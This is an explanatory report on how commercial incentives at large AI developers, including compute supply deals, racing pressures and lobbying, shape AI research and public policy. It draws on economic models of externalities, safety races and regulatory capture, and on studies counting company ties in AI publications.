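# How commercial incentives at large technology companies shape AI research and public policy

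## The companies, their incentives and what influence means

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable general AI models, known as frontier models. They also own or rent most of the chips and data centers, together called compute, that these models need. They employ many of the field's researchers, fund some of the research at universities, and try to shape the laws that will apply to them. Their commercial incentives are reasons to act that come from expected revenue, share value, funding or advantage over a rival. Whether these incentives change what researchers study and what legislators pass is an empirical question. It is hard to answer because a company can employ many people and spend heavily in a field without changing it much.

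### How the companies earn money from AI

Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.58 billion between July and September 2026. Search advertising brought in about half of that, $63.35 billion, and cloud computing, which rents out computers over the internet, brought in $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud revenue had doubled in a year, largely because of demand for AI, while search revenue grew by 12%. Google also sells its own Gemini models, but Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) reported investors' fears that AI will take business away from search.

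Microsoft earns money from AI mainly by renting out computing power and adding AI assistants to its office software. Revenue from its cloud platform, Azure, grew 48% to $33.17 billion in the same three months, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Amazon also has a cloud business, designs its own AI chips and sells a family of models called Nova. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone else on this list, so it profits whichever model succeeds. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns most of its money from advertising and uses AI to choose which posts and ads people see.

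OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fall back on. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first reached $10 billion in quarterly revenue in the three months to September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Consumers and businesses each supply about half of its revenue, and more than 100 million users pay, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. 新浪财经's *OpenAI第三季度营收升至100亿美元* (2026) describes advertising as a newer and growing source of revenue.

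Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.95 billion in the same quarter. Most of it came from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text or data that a model processes, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic's income depends on corporate AI budgets because its biggest customers are other companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The two developers' totals are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI, in some partner channels, counts only the share it keeps.

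The last of the eight, xAI, develops the Grok models and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It competes with Anthropic for customers, yet SpaceX rents data-center capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The agreement runs to May 2029, and either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites SpaceX's prospectus for the monthly figure.

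### Why suppliers became shareholders

To train a frontier model, a developer runs many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months while the system adjusts billions of internal numbers to fit its training data. Exploratory and failed runs add to the cost. Each answer to a customer also uses compute, so costs rise with sales.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to accounts seen by the *Financial Times* and reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Research and development made up $19.18 billion of that spending, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). Anthropic had $34.5 billion in expenses in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it for computing and infrastructure.

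Developers also have to reserve capacity years ahead or pay a premium. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit to a $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The company blamed mainly compute bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. By the end of September, it had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, half of it before the end of 2030. Even Alphabet cannot pay for its data centers out of current income. Gerut put its capital spending at $51.4 billion for one quarter, with $300 billion expected for 2027, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was negative.

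Few investors can afford bills of this size. Companies that supply computing power have a special reason to invest, since much of the money they put in returns to them as sales. Microsoft set the pattern in 2019, when it gave OpenAI costly cloud computing power and received extensive rights over OpenAI's work. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes an exchange between Amazon and Anthropic in April 2026. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion at once and the rest as Anthropic reached agreed milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

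The table below lists the main ties. Microsoft's stake and OpenAI's purchase commitment come from Fortune's report on OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and shares issued since then may have diluted the stake. The revenue share comes from Mawson (2026), *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*. The Amazon and Google entries come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, which is based on the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing. The Broadcom entries come from Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*, and Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

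| Supplier and developer | Shareholding | What the developer pays or owes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27%, worth about $135 billion (October 2025) | $250 billion of Azure services; a fifth of revenue, as of June 2026 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the listing price, no votes | At least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion at the listing price, no votes | At least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 |
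| Broadcom in Anthropic | About $1 billion of shares bought in November 2026, no votes | Payments for chips, toward which Broadcom offers $42 billion in loans at 9% interest |

Nvidia and Google also each committed $10 billion to a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Payments between companies can be lopsided. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue for the year, according to the accounts that 杨 reported.

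Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and sell its products. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, and each company keeps a fee. Anthropic warned investors that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or contain. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, made a similar complaint that week.

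Since the suppliers' Anthropic shares carry no votes, any pressure would have to come through the contracts. These set when Anthropic can draw money, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has ever used them to pressure Anthropic.

### The incentives that follow

Customers quickly switch to whichever model is better or cheaper, which rewards companies that move fast. During 2026 OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures, then partly caught up by releasing new models and cutting prices steeply. Meanwhile, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and it told investors that lower prices and discounts had cost it about $600 million from one quarter to the next. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the registration document,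 interprets the core of the company's plan as using AI to speed up AI development. By this account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Long contracts add pressure for revenue growth. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", so a year of flat sales would leave it paying for idle machines. Rijo found that Google can also tie $30 billion of its financing for Anthropic to revenue targets. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's value would drop from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on compute before 2031 and revenue did not keep up.

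Companies benefit from keeping their methods secret because a method stops being an advantage once rivals can read about it. Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI treats unpublished know-how as property. It gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Anthropic has a related worry that partners hosting its models may learn enough from them to improve their own.

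Reputation and liability give companies mixed incentives on safety. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals has good reason to prevent accidents, but also some reason merely to look careful. Research into a product's harms can prevent lawsuits, but it also creates documents that plaintiffs may later use in court. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also listed its dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to their investment. Such warnings may be sincere, but they also make it harder for investors to sue later over a hidden danger.

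Finally, companies gain from favorable rules. A firm may even welcome a strict rule if it can comply cheaply and a smaller rival cannot. The eight companies will often want different rules. Limits on chip exports reduce Nvidia's sales, for example, while a model developer may support them because they hold back foreign competitors.

### Legal and political terms

How far a company may act on these incentives depends partly on its legal form. A nonprofit can earn money, but it has no owners to pay profits to, and it must use its assets for its stated purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced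 AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business has also been a PBC since October 2025. A nonprofit foundation formally controls it, while at Anthropic the founders and a trust hold the decisive votes.

Directors of nonprofits and ordinary companies owe their organization a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward it and its purpose. For nonprofit directors this means serving the mission, while for directors of an ordinary company it largely means serving the shareholders.

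Lobbying means contacting legislators or officials, usually through paid staff or hired firms, to shape a law or government decision. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Preemption occurs when a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. With preemption, an AI company can face one set of rules instead of a possible fifty, or none if Congress blocks state laws without passing its own.

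### What counts as influence

A company's influence on an outcome, such as the number of papers on a topic or the wording of a bill, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the company. Nobody observes what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison. Most disputes about corporate influence are about whether that comparison is fair.

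Suppose a cloud company gives a university lab $2 million. The lab already worked on making large models cheaper to run, which is what the company wants, and over the next three years it publishes ten papers on that subject. If a public grant would have paid for the same ten papers, the company had no influence on them. If the lab would otherwise have published only four, the money added six papers without changing what the researchers wanted to study. If the lab had been about to turn to another subject, such as the errors of hiring software, the money changed the direction of its research. Direction here means which questions a lab studies, which methods it uses and which results it publishes.

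In all three stories, an outsider sees a funded lab that has produced ten papers convenient for the company. A survey comparing funded with unfunded labs would find a strong link between funding and research topic in every case. In the first story, that link is purely a selection effect, meaning that it arises because the company picked people who already suited it. The second story matters too, because if companies do this for hundreds of labs, the suitable ones grow, hire and train students while others shrink, and the field's direction shifts even though no single researcher has changed their work to please a company.

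The definition separates influence from presence, agreement and intent, which people often mistake for it. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic ties the two firms' fortunes together, and a company grant ties a professor to industry, but neither tie is yet an effect. Agreement is not enough to show influence, since a legislature may pass the bill a company wanted for reasons of its own. Nor is intent, since a leaked memo can prove that a company meant to kill a bill that would have died anyway. Influence can also be unintended, as when high salaries at AI companies drain a university department.

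"Without the company" also needs to be defined. If one firm's lobbyist were absent, a rival's may still make the same argument, so one company's influence can be close to nil while the industry's is large. Not all influence is bad. Regulatory capture is the narrower charge that an industry, by its own action, has steered regulation toward its own interests and away from the public interest. To prove it, a critic needs a defensible view of what the public interest was, as well as a comparison with what would have happened without the industry's action.

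Evidence about corporate influence comes from theory, publication records and insiders. Economic and political theory helps predict where and under what conditions influence should appear, but it can't show that influence occurred. Researchers can use publication records to count company authors and grants over decades and track which topics rise and fall. These counts are good evidence of companies' presence but weak evidence of their influence, unless an outside event changes one group's funding and leaves a similar group's unchanged. Insiders know how a decision was made and what reasons people gave for it, but there are few of them, and many have a grievance or own shares.

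Lobbying and election filings record who paid, how much, and on which issues. Comparing a company's submissions with the text of a law shows how closely they agree. A case history can give better evidence of influence if it establishes the order of events, for instance when a bill's sponsor, giving no other reason, deletes a clause days after a company asks for its removal.

Controlled experiments come closest to showing what would have happened without the money or access, because the experimenter assigns it at random. They tend to be small and somewhat artificial, and a result about one email to a legislator's office may not carry over to a campaign lasting several years. Charters, contracts and court records are most useful for showing who holds a power and who could enforce a duty. Other evidence is usually needed to show whether anyone has used that power.

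## What economic and political theory predicts

Economists explain a company's research choices by the costs and benefits to the company itself. Economists and political scientists explain laws by who gains, who loses and how easily each side can organize. Some of their models make opposite predictions.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose an AI company could run four more weeks of safety tests before releasing a model. Each week of delay would cost it $50 million in lost profit, or $200 million in all. The tests would avert $500 million of expected harm (the cost of each possible accident multiplied by its probability). The company would bear only 10% of that harm, through lawsuits, refunds and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest. Testing would therefore cost the company $200 million and save it $50 million, so it skips the tests, although society would have gained $300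 million from them.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The company in the example would test if it bore at least 40% of the harm, because its saving would then cover the $200 million cost. It isn't careless or badly informed, and better information about the harm would not change its decision.

The example counts only the company's lost profit as a cost of delay. Customers also lose something when they wait four weeks for a useful product, so the gain to society may be smaller than $300 million. It could also be larger, because profit that moves to a rival is not a loss to society. The example also assumes that the company runs either all four weeks of tests or none. Suppose instead that it could stop after any week, and that successive weeks averted $250 million, $130 million, $80 million and $40 million of harm. Society would want three weeks of tests. A company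 that bore 40% of the harm would stop after two, because the third week would save it only $32 million, less than the profit it would lose by waiting.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and good writing. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker has limited attention, so rewarding the measured task draws attention away from the other.

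If the employer can measure test scores perfectly, the best reward per unit of score is B1 − B2 × (C12/C22). B1 is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B2 is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C12 is how much harder effort on one task makes the other for the worker, and C22 is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker puts more effort into it. If B1 and B2 are both 10 and C12/C22 is 0.5, the best reward is 5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If B2 is 20 instead, the best reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this kind of result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, because the builder would hurry and neglect the details.

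An AI company can easily measure revenue, release dates and scores on standard tests, but not the accidents it averts, because they leave no event to count. Under the model, however, an employer who values both speed and safety would keep bonuses for speed low. Safety work suffers if managers do not value it or cannot weaken the incentives they themselves face. The second condition is plausible because customers and investors reward the whole company for what they can see.

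Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job with strong rewards and hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak rewards. A separate safety team roughly follows this advice, though it still has to compete with product teams for compute.

Whether rewarding reliability also improves safety depends on the sign of C12. If the work that makes a model more reliable for customers also makes it safer, C12 is negative, and rewarding reliability increases safety too. In the example above, setting C12 to −0.5 raises the best reward from 5 to 15. Much of the disagreement over whether commercial pressure harms safety research is about the value of C12, which probably differs from one kind of research to another.

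### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

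In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance when the safety level s equals μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions, because skill matters so much that cutting safety gains too little.

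When capability and safety carry equal weight in the race (μ = 1) and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If two teams care half as much about losing to each other (e = 0.5), the risk falls to zero. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

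In this model, every team loses in a disaster, including the one that causes it. Each team already counts the full harm to itself, so liability would not end the race, though it would fix the testing example. Less enmity between teams would help, and in most versions of the model, so would fewer teams.

The model fits today's companies only loosely. They compete for customers month after month rather than for a single prize, and safety does more than slow them down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion page, points out that a system has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world at all. A milder form of racing fits the testing example better. If customers would switch to a rival during the delay, each week might cost the company $100 million instead of $50 million. The company would then test only if it bore 80% of the harm, even though most of the extra loss would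 be the rival's gain.

### When research should move to companies

The usual argument for publicly funding basic research is that companies do too little of it because they cannot collect the full value of ideas that others are free to use. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) offered a different reason, based on who chooses the work. University scientists choose their own projects and accept lower pay for that freedom. Companies pay more but can direct their scientists to the most profitable task.

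In one economic model of research, a scientist prefers the practical approach to a problem with probability α and otherwise prefers an approach with no commercial value. A university lets the scientist choose, while a company requires the practical approach and pays (1 − α)z extra, where z is the scientist's distaste for unwanted work. If the practical approach succeeds with probability p and success is worth V, the company's control adds (1 − α)pV in expected value. The research therefore belongs in a company when pV is greater than z.

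The value of success, V, is small at the start of a long project because so much can still go wrong. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug worth $10 billion that has to pass ten stages. If only one project in a thousand gets through the last nine, success in the first stage is worth about $10 million. The difference between a $100,000 and a $200,000 salary matters at that point, but it hardly matters at the last stage, where success is worth the full $10 billion.

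Moving research from a university to a company too early can prevent discoveries. In an eight-stage example, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university, and the project succeeds 7.8% of the time. If it moves after one stage, the rate falls to 4.4%, because the company has to pay scientists more and so hires fewer of them. A company may also put all its scientists on a product two stages from sale and drop a more valuable project five stages away.

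Salaries are the only cost in this model, but frontier AI also requires expensive compute, and paying scientists less does not help a university much if it cannot afford the chips. The argument for keeping early research in universities is therefore strongest for theory, small experiments and studies of existing AI models. The argument also implies that a large company share of late-stage research may be efficient. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues drew from the model a testable prediction that company researchers in mouse genetics should concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

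### Concentrated interests and lobbying

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries can get this regulation by supplying the votes and resources that politicians need. An industry often prefers limits on new competitors to government subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that would share the money. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

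Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. Spread over some 200 million people, the cost was about $25 each, too little to make learning about the quotas worthwhile. Groups also face a free-rider problem, because members benefit from a law even if they contributed nothing to the campaign for it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had analyzed this problem. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers would overcome it more easily than consumers.

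His evidence was mixed. In the 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where trucks were less of a threat to railroads, as the theory predicts. They also did so where the roads were better, which ordinary concern for the public explains equally well. In his tests on occupational licensing, over half of the estimates were not statistically significant. A later ProMarket essay put overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

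Sam Peltzman generalized the theory in 1976. In his model, a politician wants support from both consumers and producers, and so sets a regulated price between the competitive price and the monopoly price. The politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from producers.

On this reasoning, AI companies should have the most political success when they agree with one another and the people who lose out are scattered. They should have less when publishers, unions or another AI company oppose them. Stigler noted that the qualities that help an industry in politics also help an organized opponent.

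Lobbyists often spend time on legislators who already agree with them, which they would have little reason to do if they were buying votes or changing minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) instead models lobbying as "a matching grant" of information and labor to chosen legislators. Suppose an office spends ten staff hours a week on AI policy, and a company's lobbyists offer twenty more hours' worth of research, draft amendments and news of what other offices plan. The work done on the company's issue triples without any change in the legislator's opinions.

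This influence would show up in which bills get written, how detailed they are and how fast they move. A researcher who looked only at votes would miss it, or would mistake a selection effect for influence, because the company's allies already voted its way. Lobbyists also approach undecided legislators, so persuasion is probably part of their work.

### Why a company might welcome a rule

A company can profit from regulation that raises its own costs if the regulation also raises its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that firms prefer high-cost rivals to low-cost ones, so raising a rival's costs can be profitable even if the rival stays in business. Hviid and Olczak (2016), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that raising rivals' fixed costs can be profitable even when the company's own fixed costs rise by as much or more.

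Suppose a licensing rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year in legal and audit fees. A small developer that earns $15 million a year closes. A large one gains overall if customers of developers that closed bring it more than $20 million a year in profit. Researchers writing on ProMarket looked for this pattern in more than 20,000 lobbying reports from across the US economy that mention specific regulatory costs. They found that larger firms were significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules with fixed costs.

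According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule that weakens competition can still improve health or safety on balance. His example is the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators.

A large developer's support for a safety law therefore has at least two explanations, self-interest and real concern, and both may be true. Exemptions for small developers help to distinguish them, because a large developer gains no advantage from compliance costs that its small rivals don't bear. Its support for a law with such an exemption is therefore harder to attribute to a desire to raise rivals' costs.

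### How to tell whether an industry has captured a regulator

Stigler recommended working out the purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected that almost every rule leaves some firms better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask a critic who alleges capture to provide three things:

- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account specific enough for opponents to prove it wrong;
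- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose a state requires the four weeks of testing in the earlier example, and companies persuade its regulator to accept one. A critic could argue that the full tests would have left society $300 million better off. But if the companies show that the tests would avert only $150 million of harm, less than their $200 million cost, the charge of capture fails, even though the companies lobbied successfully. If the critic's estimate holds, the critic must still show that the regulator changed the requirement because of the lobbying and not for another reason, such as a budget cut.

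In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission regulating railroads would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have often cited his letter as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. They accept that requiring stronger evidence will miss some real cases, but think mistaken claims of capture are now the more common error.

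Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the rule. Stigler expected industries to seek regulation, but Carpenter and Moss describe "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or removed. One of their examples is federal preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions.

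The public interest is the hardest part of the test for regulatory capture to measure. Carpenter, in a piece on ProMarket, suggests using the laws that Congress has passed as one measure. This works when an agency departs from its instructions, but not where Congress has not legislated or where the industry shaped the law. In the formal model of *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, shielding a regulator completely from industry is not generally best, because the chance to influence the regulator gives the industry a reason to produce useful information.

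### Forces that reward safety

The testing example had a bad outcome because the company bore only 10% of the harm. Optimists about commercial incentives argue that the real share is often much higher. A bank that buys an unreliable model suffers from the errors itself and can switch to another developer, so a developer that harms its customers loses sales. This incentive works when customers can see the defect, but it does little to protect people who never bought the product.

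Staff can also raise the share. If researchers dislike working for a careless company, it has to pay them more or lose them, which extends Aghion and colleagues' reasoning about pay. Aghion and colleagues report that biology jobs offering new PhDs more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less, so scientists do give up money for work they prefer. AI researchers may not do the same for safety, especially if they own company stock that gains from a fast release.

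Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that existing general law, including the law on compensation for wrongful harm, can already handle AI, and that new technology laws tend to favor large incumbents. The argument draws on Stigler and Olson, so the theory that makes critics suspicious of company lobbying can also support a case against new regulation.

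However, a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. If the $500 million of expected harm is a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, a company worth $10 billion expects to pay only $100 million, or 20% of the expected harm. It therefore skips the tests even if every victim would win in court. Its expected payment falls further if some victims cannot trace the harm to the company.

Insurance gives developers a reason to test if careful developers pay lower premiums, but removes that reason if everybody pays the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a similar example, borrowed from earlier economists, of homeowners whose fire insurance leaves them with too little incentive to prevent fires. Together, these forces should protect paying customers from visible, traceable failures much better than they protect the public from rare disasters or slow, widespread harm.

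### Predictions to test

Each prediction in the table could turn out false.

| Idea | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| External harm | Companies study failures that hurt customers more than equally serious harm to outsiders | Equal attention to both, without legal pressure |
| Measured goals | Safety work shrinks when pay and budgets depend more on sales or release dates | Safety work grows along with commercial rewards |
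| Races | Companies shorten their tests when a close rival is about to release a model | Test periods do not change with rivals' plans |
| Company control of research | Scientists who join companies move toward work closer to a product | They keep their topics and methods |
| Concentrated interests | Companies win more often on obscure provisions than on those that organized groups oppose | They win equally often on both |
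| Lobbying as help to allies | Lobbying changes how much work friendly legislators do more than how they vote | Opponents regularly change their votes after lobbying |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large developers favor fixed-cost rules and resist exemptions for small ones | Large developers support rules that bind only themselves |
| Rewards for safety | Companies with worse safety records lose customers and staff or pay more for insurance | Serious failures have no lasting commercial cost |

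## What publication records show about company influence on research

AI researchers publish much of their work openly, mostly at conferences, and each paper lists its authors' employers and often its funders. Counting the papers that list company authors or funders is therefore possible but slow, and selection effects make it hard to infer company influence from these counts.

### How many papers have company ties

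The share of AI papers found to have company ties depends heavily on how a tie is defined. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, searched 78,187 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They found that 14% of the papers from 2022 had at least one author employed by one of the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, searched much the same archive for authors at any for-profit company and found at least one on 36% of the papers from that year. The first count can miss private companies such as OpenAI, while the second gives a small translation firm the same weight as Google.

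Counting company-affiliated authors also misses research that companies fund but don't co-write. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Their count is a lower bound because authors sometimes forget or choose not to acknowledge a funder. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, counted both author affiliations and funding, but only for 100 highly cited papers from the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS.

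| Study | What counts as a company tie | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | An author at any company | 24% (2008–09) | 55% (2018–19) |
| Birhane and colleagues | A company author or company funding | 45% (2008–09) | 79% (2018–19) |
| Abdalla and colleagues | An author at one of 100 large technology companies | 5% (2017) | 14% (2022) |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | An author at any for-profit company | Under 25% (2002–2018) | 36% (2022) |
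| Gnewuch and colleagues | Company funding in the acknowledgements | 4% (2016) | 9% (2022) |

The 79% is so high partly because it describes the papers that other researchers cite most. Birhane and colleagues also quote figures for all papers at the same two conferences, taken from Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed's 2020 analysis of 57 computer science conferences. In that data, the share with a company author rose from 10% in 2005 to 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS in 2019. Ahmed and Wahed called the result a "compute divide", in which large companies and the elite universities that work with them could afford the hardware that modern methods need, and other universities fell behind.

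Companies mostly publish together with academics. Just 2.7% of the papers that Bosten and Kleinberg examined had only company authors, which is about a tenth of the papers with any company author. Comparing "industry papers" with "academic papers" therefore usually means comparing joint work with purely academic work.

Company funding also fell at the end of the period that Gnewuch and colleagues studied, from 11% of papers in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suspect that companies were starting to skip conferences. Meta and OpenAI, for example, released their reports on LLaMA and GPT-4 without peer review, and people still read them. If companies were skipping conferences, the share of conference papers they funded could have fallen even as their importance grew.

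### Who pays the professors

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and student fellowships, 84% of the professors whose history they could trace had some tie to these companies.

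The first number is uncertain because the funding of 118 professors is unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had company money, to 73%, if all of them did. The measure is also broad, since a single award from fifteen years ago counts as much as a lab that depends on Google's funding today.

Abdalla and Abdalla worried most about professors who write on the ethics of AI, because governments ask academics for advice on regulation. Among those with known funding, 19 of 33 (58%) had received company money. The share was the same among AI professors in general (48 of 83). Ties of any kind were more common in the ethics group, at 97% against 88%, though in a group of 33 that gap is only about three people. Companies therefore seem to have funded AI professors at these four universities without singling out ethicists.

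The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry program to recruit friendly scientists. The industry's research council paid for much sound science, including basic research on cancer, while steering money away from the effects of smoking. Historians know the council's motives because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents for technology companies. They argue that professors who need grants will adjust their proposals to suit the funder, but they do not claim that these companies intend to distort research.

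A broader sample suggests that not all researchers need company funding. Abdalla and colleagues checked the CVs of 681 authors from a leading natural language processing conference in 2022. Among professors with information online, 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe had received company funding. European professors published at the same conference even though far fewer of them had received it. Students were more likely than professors to have had company support, and 74% of those with information online had held a company scholarship or internship.

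### What citations can and cannot measure

A company could also steer the field without paying outside researchers, if they build on what it publishes. Citations are the usual measure of this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six leading US universities, between January 2020 and March 2025. It split the credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, or about 78 per paper, while the universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper.

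Gnewuch and colleagues found a similar gap by funder. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. The gap looks larger in their best-known figures, which report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% of the other two groups. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) This ratio usually falls as a group grows, even if its papers are cited just as often. The calculation therefore favors the company-funded group, which was by far the smallest, with 4,801 papers against 25,190 and 19,820, so the medians are a fairer comparison.

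The same paper describes company-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it mostly builds on other company-funded research, but the evidence for this is thin. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average across funding types. The other two groups cited their own papers by a larger margin, so company-funded papers were the least insular of the three. The works they cited were also about three months newer on average than those cited by papers without funding (4.79 years old against 5.03).

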